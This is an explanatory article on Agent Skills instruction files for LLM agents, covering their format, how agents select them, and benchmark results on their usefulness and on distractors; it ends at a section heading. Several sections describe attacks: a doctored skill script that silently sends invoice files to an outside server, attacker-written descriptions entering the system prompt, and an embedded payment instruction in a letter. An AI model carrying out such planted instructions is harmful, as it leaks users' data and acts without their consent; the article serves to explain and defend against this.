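# Skill libraries for LLM agents: how agents choose instruction files, and what poor or hostile entries do

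## What a skill file is and how an agent comes to read it

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can open when a task calls for it. The central file, SKILL.md, is plain text and explains how to do one kind of job, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing a contract. People write skills because a language model with broad general knowledge often lacks the procedures of a particular trade or firm, and a skill supplies them without retraining the model. People also publish skills, so an agent may work from instructions that its user neither wrote nor read.

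An agent with many skills installed chooses which ones to read for each task, normally based only on each skill's name and a description of a sentence or two. Whether a skill library makes an agent more reliable, and whether a stranger's skill can do damage, depends largely on how the agent makes that choice and what happens before and after it.

An agent here is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives an observation, reasons about it, takes an action and receives the next observation. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the actions that the model requests (such as opening a file or running a command) and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's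 Codex both provide a harness for their companies' models.

Everything the model can consider at once has to fit into its context window, a limited stretch of text measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the contents of opened files and the output of every command share that space.

### One skill, file by file

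Suppose that the accounts department of a small wholesaler checks supplier invoices against purchase orders every month and wants an agent to do the checking. Someone in the department writes this skill, an invented one:

```
invoice-matching/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── match.py
├── references/
│   └── foreign-currency.md
└── assets/
    └── exceptions-template.xlsx
```

The file SKILL.md reads:

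```
---
name: invoice-matching
description: Checks supplier invoices against purchase orders and lists
  mismatches. Use when the user asks to match or reconcile invoices.
---

# Invoice matching

1. Run scripts/match.py on the invoice folder and the order list.
2. If an invoice is not in euros, read references/foreign-currency.md.
3. Ignore differences under 2 euros. Enter all others in a copy of
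   assets/exceptions-template.xlsx.
4. Never mark an invoice as approved. A person does that.
```

The lines between the dashes form the frontmatter, which is written in YAML, a simple notation of field names and values. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires two fields. The name may have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the name of the folder. The description may have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The *Specification* gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. The name and description make up the metadata, the only part of the skill that the agent has before it opens the file.

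The body follows the frontmatter, and authors may write whatever they like in it. The specification recommends including step-by-step instructions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. It also recommends keeping the body under 500 lines and moving longer material to separate files. The three subfolders are optional. By convention, `scripts/` holds code that the agent can run, `references/` holds further reading, and `assets/` holds templates, images and data.

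In their survey, Zhou and colleagues write the same parts as a formula, S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the auxiliary resources, and C the conditions under which the skill applies. In the invoice skill, M is the body of SKILL.md, R is the script, the currency note and the spreadsheet template, and C is the description. Zhou and colleagues call a skill hybrid if its resources include both text and code, and they note that hybrid skills take the most work to keep consistent. For example, step 1 of the invoice skill fails if a colleague renames `match.py` without updating SKILL.md.

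A small program, skills-ref, checks that a skill's frontmatter is valid and that its name follows the rules. It does not check the instructions, so a skill can pass even if all of them are wrong.

Skills differ from tools, which are operations that a harness offers to a model, such as a web search or a database query. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other companies' services. OpenAI's developer documentation says that an MCP server provides data, authorization and actions, while a skill provides reusable instructions and examples. For example, a search tool lets an agent search, but instructions on when a search is worthwhile and what to do if it returns nothing belong in a skill.

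### From the list to the file

Skills reach the model in stages, an arrangement known as progressive disclosure. The format's website, Agent Skills, calls the stages discovery, activation and execution. The wholesaler's agent goes through all three when it handles one ordinary request: "Here are October's invoices. Which ones don't agree with the orders?"

Discovery happens at startup, before the user types anything. The harness finds the installed skills and puts each one's name and description into the system prompt, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes. Codex also adds each file's path. The model therefore starts with a list that includes `invoice-matching` but not the four steps in that skill's body.

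At activation, the model compares the request with the descriptions and judges which skill, if any, fits. Willison (2025), a software developer, published part of the Codex prompt on his weblog that December. In it, OpenAI told the model that the description "is the primary trigger signal; rely on it to decide applicability", and that when unsure it should first ask the user a short question. OpenAI revised the passage on 5 January 2026, partly to remove confusing trigger wording, according to Verma's change note in *Agent IDE* (2026), a copy of the Codex code. In *Agent Skills*, the Codex documentation as it stood in May 2026, OpenAI still explains that Codex can choose a skill when the task matches its description, and advises authors to put the main use and the trigger words at the front.

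Once the model has chosen a skill, it requests SKILL.md as it would any other file, and the harness adds the body of the file to the context window. A user can also skip the matching by naming the skill, which in Codex means typing a dollar sign followed by the skill's name.

In the execution stage, the agent works through the steps. It runs `match.py`, which compares 200 invoices with the order list and prints eleven mismatches. Anthropic says Claude can run a bundled script without loading the script or its input into the context window, so only the eleven lines of output are added here. One of the eleven invoices is in Swiss francs, so the agent opens `foreign-currency.md`, which it would leave closed in a month without foreign invoices. Willison's copy of the Codex prompt also has a rule for this, which is to open the specific files that the request needs and "don't bulk-load everything".

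Harness makers have differed on how much of SKILL.md an agent should read. The specification assumes that the agent loads the entire file when it activates the skill. The December 2025 Codex prompt included an instruction to read "only enough to follow the workflow", but OpenAI's May 2026 documentation describes Codex as reading the full instructions. An agent that read only part of the invoice skill could miss the ban on approving invoices, which is in the last line.

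The saving from all this is easy to work out. The specification estimates metadata at about 100 tokens per skill and recommends a body of under 5,000. Take a library of 100 skills, each with 100 tokens of metadata and a body of 3,000. Loading everything would cost

100 × (100 + 3,000) = 310,000 tokens

before the agent had done any work. Loading all the metadata and a single body costs

100 × 100 + 3,000 = 13,000 tokens,

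or about one twenty-fourth as much. If the agent opens a wrong skill and then the right one, the bill rises to 16,000, which is still small. The greater risk in a wrong pick is that an unsuitable procedure now sits in the context window next to the task.

A skill's body uses no tokens until the agent opens it, but its metadata is added to every session. With 1,000 skills, the metadata list alone would take 100,000 tokens, and the harness would have to leave some of it out.

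### Four decisions between publication and action

A skill affects a task only if it is added to the library, included in the slate (the candidates the model sees for that task), read, and followed. People and software share these decisions, and any one decision can be wrong even when the others are right.

A person can add a skill to a library by writing it or by installing someone else's. Agents write skills too. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that distil them from an agent's earlier runs, generate them for the task at hand, or extract them from documents and code repositories. Skills can also arrive without anyone installing them. Codex looks for skills in a project's working directory and every directory above it, up to the repository root, so a programmer who fetches a colleague's latest code can receive new skills with it.

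A newer way for an agent to receive skills is through an MCP server. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports on a feature, announced by Anthropic on 24 November 2026, that lets a server's operator supply skills alongside its tools. The user installs nothing separately, and the skills change whenever the operator updates the server. Anthropic released the feature as a beta and turned it on by default for its individual paid plans. Diario TI notes that the announcement does not explain how anyone reviews these instructions. Even a check at the time of connection would cover only the skills the server offered that day.

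The slate of skills shown to the agent can include everything in a small library, but the harness or a separate search step has to cut it down for a large one. Codex limits its initial list to roughly 2% of the model's context window, or to 8,000 characters when it does not know the window's size. When the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions; with very large collections, it may also leave out some skills and show a warning. For a 200,000-token window, the limit is 4,000 tokens, enough for about 40 skills at the specification's estimate of 100 tokens each. Under the 8,000-character limit, 100 skills would have an average of 80 characters each for name, path and description.

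If its description were cut to 80 characters, the invoice skill would lose its second sentence, which contains the instructions on when to use it. An agent can therefore miss a correctly written skill that the model would have recognised from the full description. Installing many skills "just in case" makes this more likely for all of them.

Whether an agent opens a skill at the right time depends mostly on the skill's description. If the description is too broad, the agent opens the skill for tasks it doesn't suit, and if it is too narrow, the agent never opens it. In March 2026, Anthropic added a feature to its skill-writing tool that tests a description against sample prompts and proposes edits. According to @IT's *AIエージェントの「スキル」の品質低下を防ぐ？* (2026), the company ran it on six of its public document skills and reported more accurate triggering for five. This suggests that even Anthropic, which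 invented the format, had not got its descriptions right by hand, but a vendor's result on six of its own skills doesn't show how often agents choose badly in general.

Reading nothing is also a choice, and for a task that no skill fits it is the correct one.

**How far the agent follows the file.** An agent can open the right file and still skip a step. It might apply the two-euro tolerance to an invoice in francs, or mark invoices as approved because the user seemed to want the job finished. It can also make the opposite mistake and carry out a file line by line when the first paragraph shows that the file is for a different task. Reducing one of these failures tends to increase the other. A strong tendency to follow whatever skill is open works well only in a carefully kept library. Ideally, compliance would depend on the file's content, but that requires the model to judge a procedure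 it opened because it didn't have one of its own.

A mistake in one decision can also cause problems in later ones. Zhou and colleagues note that an incomplete skill is harder to retrieve, a weak retrieval signal can activate an unsuitable procedure, and a stale dependency can break a skill that used to work. The pass rate alone, meaning the share of attempts that a benchmark's checker accepts, doesn't show which of these problems caused a failure. If the agent fails to reconcile the invoices, the correct skill may have been absent, unlisted, unopened or ignored, and each problem needs a different fix.

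### Irrelevant, low-quality, misleading and malicious entries

Researchers use "distractor" for any skill that is offered to the agent but not needed for the task. Distractors can have little else in common, so results from an experiment with one kind may not apply to another.

An *irrelevant* skill covers something other than the task at hand. Even a good skill on slide design is irrelevant to the invoice task, though it may be the right one for a later task. An irrelevant skill takes up room on the list, and an agent may occasionally open it by mistake.

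A *low-quality* skill covers the right subject but is thin, outdated or broken. Its body might advise the agent to "check all invoices carefully", which the model would do anyway, or its script might depend on software that no longer runs. The agent loses time and, at best, falls back on its general knowledge.

A *misleading* skill looks right for the task but gives the wrong procedure. For example, a firm that checks invoices against delivery notes might write a good skill called `invoice-reconciliation`. If a user needs invoices checked against purchase orders instead, the skill's description fits the request about as well as the correct one does, but an agent that follows it exactly will produce a tidy, wrong list of exceptions. The firm meant no harm, and the skill works for its own invoices.

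A *malicious* skill is one that somebody published to harm the user or take over the agent. For example, the script in a copy of `invoice-matching` could match the invoices correctly and then send the whole folder to an outside server. This skill would perform as well as the original on any test that checks only the finished spreadsheet.

Misleading and malicious skills therefore escape different checks. A trial that scores only task success can miss the data theft, and a scanner that looks for hostile code won't flag a well-meant procedure written for a different firm. The categories also overlap, since an attacker who wants the agent to open a skill has good reason to make it look relevant, and a malicious file may be badly written too.

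An attacker can also influence the agent before it opens the file. The description goes into the system prompt at startup, so whoever writes it controls up to 1,024 characters of that prompt in every session, unless the harness shortens the description.

### Why a skill differs from an ordinary document

If an agent is summarising a supplier's letter that contains the sentence "transfer the outstanding balance to this account", it should report the sentence and not make the transfer, because the letter is only material for the task. A skill, by contrast, is written for the agent to carry out, and OpenAI advises skill authors to write in imperative steps. A blanket rule against obeying outside text would therefore protect the user from hostile skills but also make every installed skill useless.

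Scripts add risk because they run in the agent's environment with the permissions that the harness grants there. If commands in that environment can read the customer database and reach the internet, so can `match.py`. An experimental frontmatter field, `allowed-tools`, lets the skill's author list tools as approved in advance, for example every command of the version-control program Git. Support for the field differs between harnesses. Where a harness honours it, the author helps decide what the agent may do without asking its user.

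When Anthropic introduced the format, it warned that a malicious skill may introduce vulnerabilities or direct Claude to leak data and take unintended actions. The company recommended installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others before use, with particular attention to code dependencies, bundled files, and instructions or code that connect to outside networks.

That advice asks a person to check the skill before installing it, and the format's design gives a reason to do so. When the agent chooses a skill, it has seen only the description. It may also run a script without ever loading the code, since running scripts unseen is one way the format saves tokens. The harmful line in a doctored `match.py` could therefore run during a task without ever appearing in the model's context window. Few people audit a folder of scripts before trying it out, and attackers have already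 exploited this on ClawHub, a public registry.

### Where the format came from

Skill libraries predate SKILL.md. Zhou and colleagues treat Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, as the canonical early case. Voyager turned successful action sequences into executable code for later use. Each entry in such a library has already worked for the same agent in the same world. A public registry of text files offers no such assurance, because an author may have written an entry for a different model, harness or purpose.

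Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code and launched them in October 2025. Its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) says that within weeks developers had put thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for rival products, including Codex. OpenAI soon followed with a note for Codex, *Skills (experimental)* (2025), dated 1 December, which warned users to expect breaking changes. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* reports that a developer, Elias Judin, found skill directories in OpenAI's software that month with the same file names and metadata format as Anthropic's. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025.

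By October 2026, Anthropic counted more than 70 agent platforms that had integrated the skill format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. The company also cited a million published skills. Jones traces that figure to listings on a single registry, skills.sh, in *Agent Skills*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block the year before. The foundation confirmed the transfer the same day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The transfer covers the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the domain agentskills.io. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the format as individuals, under two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag. Jones adds that a steering committee from several companies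 will guide the format and that the specification carries open licences.

The transfer to the Linux Foundation changed who maintains the format but not the files themselves. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out that the specification had no version number at that point. Two products could both claim to support Agent Skills yet differ in how they list skills or whether they honour `allowed-tools`, and there was no numbered version to check them against. For the same reason, the results of a 2026 experiment in one harness may not hold in another that reads the same files. Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers begin with versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

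## Trials with and without skills

The most direct way to test whether a skill helps is to give an agent the same task with and without it. The model, harness and checker also stay the same, so any difference in the pass rate comes from the skill or from chance. Chance has a large effect because a model rarely works through a task in exactly the same way twice, so experimenters repeat each run or average over many tasks.

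A trial of the `invoice-matching` skill, for example, could use a folder of 200 invoices with eleven known mismatches. The agent would list the mismatches three times with the skill installed and three times without it, and a script would accept a list only if it contained exactly those eleven. If the script accepted one of the three lists made without the skill and all three made with it, the gain would be 67 percentage points, but a difference of only two runs could easily be due to chance.

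In 2026, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points on one benchmark that uses this design, but changed the average score on another by only a third of a point.

### Large gains on selected tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected tasks from outside contributors in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task comes with data files, one or more skills, a reference solution and a test script, and a run passes only if it satisfies every test. The task instructions never mention the skills. Skills may not contain file names, values or exact command sequences from the task, so that they don't give away the answer.

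The latest version, from mid-2026, has 87 tasks and 18 configurations, each pairing one model with one harness. Each configuration ran each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and all 18 configurations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for Z.ai's GLM 5.1, both in the open-source harness OpenHands.

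The ten tasks where skills helped most account for nearly half of the total gain. Their pass rate rose by 67 points on average, while the other 77 tasks gained about 10 points each. In one of the ten, the agent must identify flood-prone stations from US river-gauge records. Agents could apply the US Geological Survey's standard method but seldom chose it without the skill. They improvised their statistics instead and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which named the probability distribution the Survey uses for flood frequencies and the functions for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

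The gain from skills also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their makers' harnesses.

A second team, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, repeated the experiment in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (October 2026), running the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills helped on average in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. The only combination that both teams tested, GPT-5.5 in Codex, gained 11.9 points in this study and 19.7 in SkillsBench. Skills therefore helped on average in both studies, but the size of the gain is uncertain by several points even for one model in one harness.

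### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In the first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, the agent had to write down the relevant procedures before it started the task. Across five configurations, this lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points compared with no skills, while the curated skills in that version raised it by 16.2 points. Self-written procedures raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate by 1.4 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 5.6.

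In the latest version, one session writes a skill, using Anthropic's published skill for doing so, and a fresh session then attempts the task with the new skill. The losses were larger than before, at 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Bad instructions explain only part of this. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the generated skill. In Claude Code, the session that wrote the skill sometimes used up the run before the second session produced anything.

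In one task, which asks for the mass of a 3D-scanned object, the generated skill itself caused the failure. It gave the scan's units as millimetres, without any caveat, and included a script to convert them. In both runs the agent used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so even this case is less clear than it looks.

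The two versions tested two ways of producing skills on the spot. Neither tested skills that a model drafts and a person then corrects.

### Little effect on software projects

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Skills-Bench* by starting from public skills for software engineering and writing tasks to match each one. Each task sets a requirement for a real open-source project, frozen at one point in its history, and automated tests derived from the requirement check the result.

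The version current in October 2026 covers 98 skills with ten requirements each. Four configurations attempted every requirement with and without the skill: GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in both harnesses. The average score was 76.59% without the skill and 76.93% with it. The score is the share of a requirement's checks that a run passes, so an almost correct result gets most of the credit, whereas it would get none under SkillsBench.

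Han and colleagues use a statistical test to sort the skills into helpful ("Golden"), harmful and ineffective. For each skill, they average the change in score on each requirement across the four configurations, giving ten numbers, one per requirement. If the skill had no effect, each number would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs in every possible way (2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns) and finds the share of patterns with an average at least as extreme as the observed one. If that share is below 5%, the skill counts as helpful when the observed average is positive and harmful when it is negative. Otherwise it counts as ineffective.

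The test classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as ineffective. "Ineffective" means that the test detected no reliable effect, and ten requirements are a small sample. A skill that changes the score on only four of them can't pass the test, however large the changes are, because four changes have only 16 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, and at least one of these will always be as extreme as the observed result.

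The six statistically significant results also call for caution. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, about five would reach significance by chance even if no skill had any effect. Two of the six look solid because the skill moved the score by more than ten points in the same direction in every configuration. Overall, `viper-configuration` raised the score by 17.7 points and `asyncio-patterns` lowered it by 17.0. The other four skills each changed the overall score by less than five points.

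All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, a software library that reads a program's settings. Only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill did, and in the other 20 the agents often wrote their own settings reader that failed the checks.

Sometimes the same skill helps one agent and does nothing for another. The skill for Vitest, a testing tool, added 41.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex. Without the skill, that agent installed Vitest in only four of ten tasks, and in the rest it submitted code without running the project's own tests. The other three configurations already installed Vitest nearly every time, so they had little to gain from the skill.

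### How a well-meant skill does harm

One instructive failure in SWE-Skills-Bench involves `github-actions-templates`, a skill that counts as ineffective overall. It contains templates for workflows, the files that specify which tests or deployments GitHub's automation service runs. One task is to write four reusable workflows in a project's `ci/` folder. Without the skill, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code writes all four there and passes all 16 checks.

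The skill contains a template for this type of workflow. The template's first line gives its location as `.github/workflows/`, the folder where GitHub looks for a project's own workflows. With the skill installed, the agent copies that location and puts its files in `.github/workflows/ci/`. The checker looks in `ci/` and finds nothing, so 14 of the 16 checks fail and the score drops from 100% to 12.5%. Scores also fall sharply on two more of the skill's ten requirements for the same reason. Across all ten, the skill lowers Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 22.8 points.

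The template is correct for a project meant to run its own workflows. But the skill covers far more than the task needs, and the agent followed one of the unneeded details instead of the user's explicit instruction. This happened in other tasks as well. Han and colleagues found 118 pairs of runs in which the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of those pairs, the output was missing or in the wrong place only in the run with the skill. They advise skill authors to prefer general guidance to templates with fixed paths and values.

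Skills also lowered scores on 16 of 84 SkillsBench tasks in the February version and 13 of 87 in the latest one. Most of the drops in the latest version are tiny. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs, and a drop of 1.9 points is a difference of one.

But an average over 18 configurations can hide a large loss in one of them. One of the 13 tasks is to sequence exam blocks by any method, but its skills favour integer programming, an exact optimisation technique that is easy to set up wrongly. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the runs with skills, it left terms out of the formula, corrected the mistake and then kept debugging the search until time ran out. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills.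 When its solver stopped early in one run, it switched to a simpler method and checked the files before delivering them.

On 32 of the 87 tasks in this study, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Some of these mixed results are probably noise, since each condition had only three runs. Still, the exam task shows how a sound procedure can harm an agent that can't carry it out and doesn't abandon it.

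### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Selection is a likely reason that SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench report different results. SkillsBench accepts a task only if it is much easier with skills than without, and reviewers run agents both ways before they decide. They accepted 87 of 400 submissions. Li and colleagues also drew the skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale, and they describe the result as an optimistic scenario. The average gain on tasks chosen this way can't be used to estimate the gain on tasks in general. SWE-Skills-Bench also matches its tasks to skills, but it derives them from the skills' stated abilities, whether or not those abilities help an agent.

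In a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and replaced that skill with ones from two public registries. The table gives pass rates for the registry skill that an automatic ranking placed first for relevance.

| Configuration | No skill | Most relevant public skill | Benchmark's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 49.3% |
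| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 18.8% |

Models scored 4 to 7 points lower with the public skills than with the benchmark's own. The public skills still helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but the gain shrank by more than half for GPT-5.5 and by about a quarter for DeepSeek. Qwen did worse with the public skill than with none. Part of the gain in SkillsBench therefore comes from using tailored skills.

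Baseline strength explains much less. An agent that already passes nearly every check has little to gain from skills. This limited the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, in which Haiku 4.5 passed every task unaided for 25 of the 49 skills. The latest version leaves more room to improve, since agents without skills fall 23.4 points short of a perfect score. Skills raised scores by 0.34 points, or about 1.5% of that shortfall. In SkillsBench, they made up for about a quarter of the shortfall.

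Weaker agents don't reliably gain more from skills, either. Across the 18 configurations in SkillsBench, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain from them is close to zero. The weakest configuration, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Qwen without skills and also gained more from them in every harness. An agent seems to need some ability before it can use a procedure.

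The gain from skills varies widely by subject. Among the eleven domains in the February version of SkillsBench, software engineering had the smallest gain, at 4.5 points, and healthcare had the largest, at 51.9. A benchmark of only software tasks should therefore show a small effect. Li and colleagues suggest that skills add least where a model already has a strong approach, and developers have trained these models heavily on code. The 4.5 points came from only 16 tasks, selected in the same way as the others, so selection could plausibly account for the rest of the gap.

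Scoring doesn't explain why the average gain was larger in SkillsBench. The first version of SWE-Skills-Bench also used all-or-nothing passes, and its average gain was still only 1.2 points. A firm that wants to know how skills would affect its own work should look at results from its own field, or run a small paired trial, before relying on either average.

### A relevant skill and a useful one

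The public-skill experiment also tested how well relevance predicts usefulness. Cheng and colleagues picked the five most relevant skills for each of the 23 tasks from a collection of 37,596. They ran all five in each of the three configurations, which gives 69 comparisons. In 16 of these, at least one lower-ranked skill had a higher pass rate than the most relevant one. Some of the 16 will be due to chance, since each skill had three runs and any of the four lower-ranked skills could score higher by luck.

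A relevant skill can fall short of what a task requires. In one task, the agent has to convert laboratory results to consistent units. The top-ranked skill, `medical-unit-converter`, converts a value once the user states its current and desired units. The records don't include units, so the agent has to infer them from which values are physiologically plausible. It also has to drop incomplete rows and repair the number formats. The second-ranked skill, `clinical-data-cleaner`, gives guidance on these steps.

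Cheng and colleagues turned this observation into a score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 break each task into basic operations and judge whether a skill supports each one fully, supports it partly, ignores it or conflicts with it. The score is

(F + 0.5 × P − C) / N,

where F, P and C are the numbers of operations with full support, partial support and a conflict, and N is the number of operations in the task. If a task has six operations and a skill fully supports three, partly supports two and conflicts with one, the skill scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 6 = 0.5.

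Picking the skill with the best score instead of the most relevant one raised the pass rate by 4.35 points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and by 5.80 for Qwen. Each configuration attempted 23 tasks three times, so these gains represent only three or four extra passes out of 69. The researchers also devised the score after seeing results on the same tasks, and they say it needs testing on new ones. Its practical use is limited too, because computing it requires the whole skill, while an agent usually chooses from the name and description alone.

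### Whether agents use what they retrieve

A paired trial measures the effect of having a skill available, so its average includes runs in which the agent never opened the skill, or opened it and carried on as before. If an agent reads a skill in half of its runs and gains 20 points in those, the average gain is 10 points.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, looked only at tasks for which the agent had retrieved a skill. In their September study, 17 models solved short programming and mathematics problems and could search a library of eight or nine skills. The search tool returned the full text of up to three skills at a time. For each problem on which a model had retrieved something, Cho and Park compared the outcome with the same model's attempt without the search tool. Their measure is

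(b − c) / n,

where b is the number of problems solved only with the search tool, c the number solved only without it, and n the number of problems with a retrieval.

DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, retrieved skills on 78 of 80 Python exercises in one sample. It solved one exercise that it had failed without skills and failed 19 that it had solved without them, so the effect was (1 − 19) / 78, or −23.1 points. A cruder comparison gives the opposite result: the model did 46.2 points better on the exercises where it retrieved a skill than on the two where it didn't. Besides the small size of the second group, this comparison is limited because models choose when to search, so the two groups can differ in difficulty.

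Retrieval did not hurt every model. Qwen3-235B gained 15.5 points on another set of programming problems.

Cho and Park collected 85 cases from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the run with skills failed and the run without them succeeded. GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and found no sign in 58 of them that the answer drew on the retrieved text. Human annotators also labelled 50 of the cases. Their majority view matched GPT-5.5's in 84% of those 50 on whether the answer had engaged with the skill at all, but agreement was lower on finer distinctions.

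When Cho and Park replaced the skills with uninformative filler, DeepSeek-V3.2 still lost 10.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 5.0. Some of the damage therefore apparently comes from the search itself or from the extra text in the context window, whatever that text contains. SkillsBench has no comparable test with filler, so its gains combine the effects of the instructions and a longer context.

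These losses may be larger or smaller in current coding agents. The two models are old by late-2026 standards, the problems need only a short answer, and the models had no project files or commands to work with. The study still shows that a high retrieval rate is not evidence of benefit.

### What the experimenters supply

In both benchmarks, the agent receives skills already chosen for its task. SkillsBench provides between one and seven. In the latest version of SWE-Skills-Bench, the agent gets only the skill that the task was based on, and the prompt invokes it. Cheng and colleagues also tell the agent to consult and use the skills, so the gains they report include the effect of that instruction.

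Experimenters can also supply the coordination between skills. For 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues wrote plans by hand showing which skill produces each intermediate file and which later steps depend on it. Pass rates were 6.5 to 11.4 points higher with a plan than with the same skills alone. In a task about reading receipts, the plan required the agent to save the recognised text before extracting dates and amounts. In one run, the agent went back to that text, corrected the extracted fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed that task in all three runs with the plan and in none without it.

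An ordinary user doesn't give the agent the right skill or a plan. The agent has to choose from a set of skills that may include dozens of distractors, may omit the correct skill, or may contain nothing that fits. Paired trials with hand-picked skills don't test this choice. Other experiments test it in stages, first adding distractors and then removing the correct skill.

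## Experiments that add distractors to the list

A distractor experiment starts from a paired trial and lengthens the list with skills that the task doesn't need. Everything else stays the same, including the task, its files, its checker and the correct skills, so any drop in performance must come from the longer list or from how the agent chooses from it.

Agents usually do worse when the list includes distractors. In some studies they read too few skills or none, and in others they pick the wrong ones. These problems need different remedies, since a stronger reminder to use skills could reduce the first but worsen the second.

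### A thousand irrelevant skills

In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and Zhang took 82 tasks from SkillsBench and installed each task's correct skills together with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 others. They drew the others at random from more than 20,000 skills on a public marketplace, so most had nothing to do with the task. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times with each number of added skills. The table gives averages over the three models.

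| Irrelevant skills added | Correct skills read | Runs that read no skill | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The second column is recall of skills read, the share of a task's correct skills that the agent opened. Pass@3 is the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of its three runs, so it is a more lenient measure than the average pass rates from the paired trials.

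With 1,000 distractors, more than half of the runs opened no skill at all, even though the prompt required the agent to check for a matching skill before running any commands. Most of the skills that agents did read were correct, and only 7.2% of runs at that size read any distractor. In about half of those, the agent picked a near-duplicate of a correct skill that it had missed, such as `excel` instead of `xlsx`.

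Recall fell on simple tasks too, from 91.9% to 38.0% on those with a single correct skill. On tasks with four or more correct skills, it fell from 58.8% to 14.8%.

Liu, Chen and Zhang repeated the test on 37 of the tasks with three proprietary models. With 1,000 distractors added, recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Opus had the highest recall of the three without distractors and the lowest with them.

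### Why task success fell less

Recall fell by 46 points, but Pass@3 fell by only 13. Liu, Chen and Zhang explain that strong agents can often solve a task without the skill they failed to read. In their runs with skills switched off, the three models still had an average Pass@3 of about 29%, so an agent that ignored every skill would not be expected to score much below that.

The loss is much steeper when measured from the score without skills. Skills added about 22 points to Pass@3 when the list held only correct ones, and about 9 points when it also held 1,000 distractors. Agents therefore lost roughly 58% of the benefit, close to the 63% relative fall in recall. MiniMax M2.5 lost nearly all of it, as its Pass@3 of 29.3% with 1,000 distractors was only two tasks better than its score without skills.

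Pass@3 also hides some failures because a task passes if any one of three runs succeeds. If an agent opens a necessary skill in half of its runs, and the runs are independent, it will open the skill at least once in three attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A user who runs the agent once has only a 50% chance that it opens the skill.

Task success can therefore stay high even when agents fail to use the right skills. With 100 distractors, GLM-5 read far fewer correct skills (55.0%, down from 79.6%) but solved only one task fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost only one of its 37 tasks between the shortest list and the longest. Someone who monitored only finished work would have noticed almost nothing in either case until the model met a task it couldn't solve without a skill.

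### Choosing alone and choosing during a task

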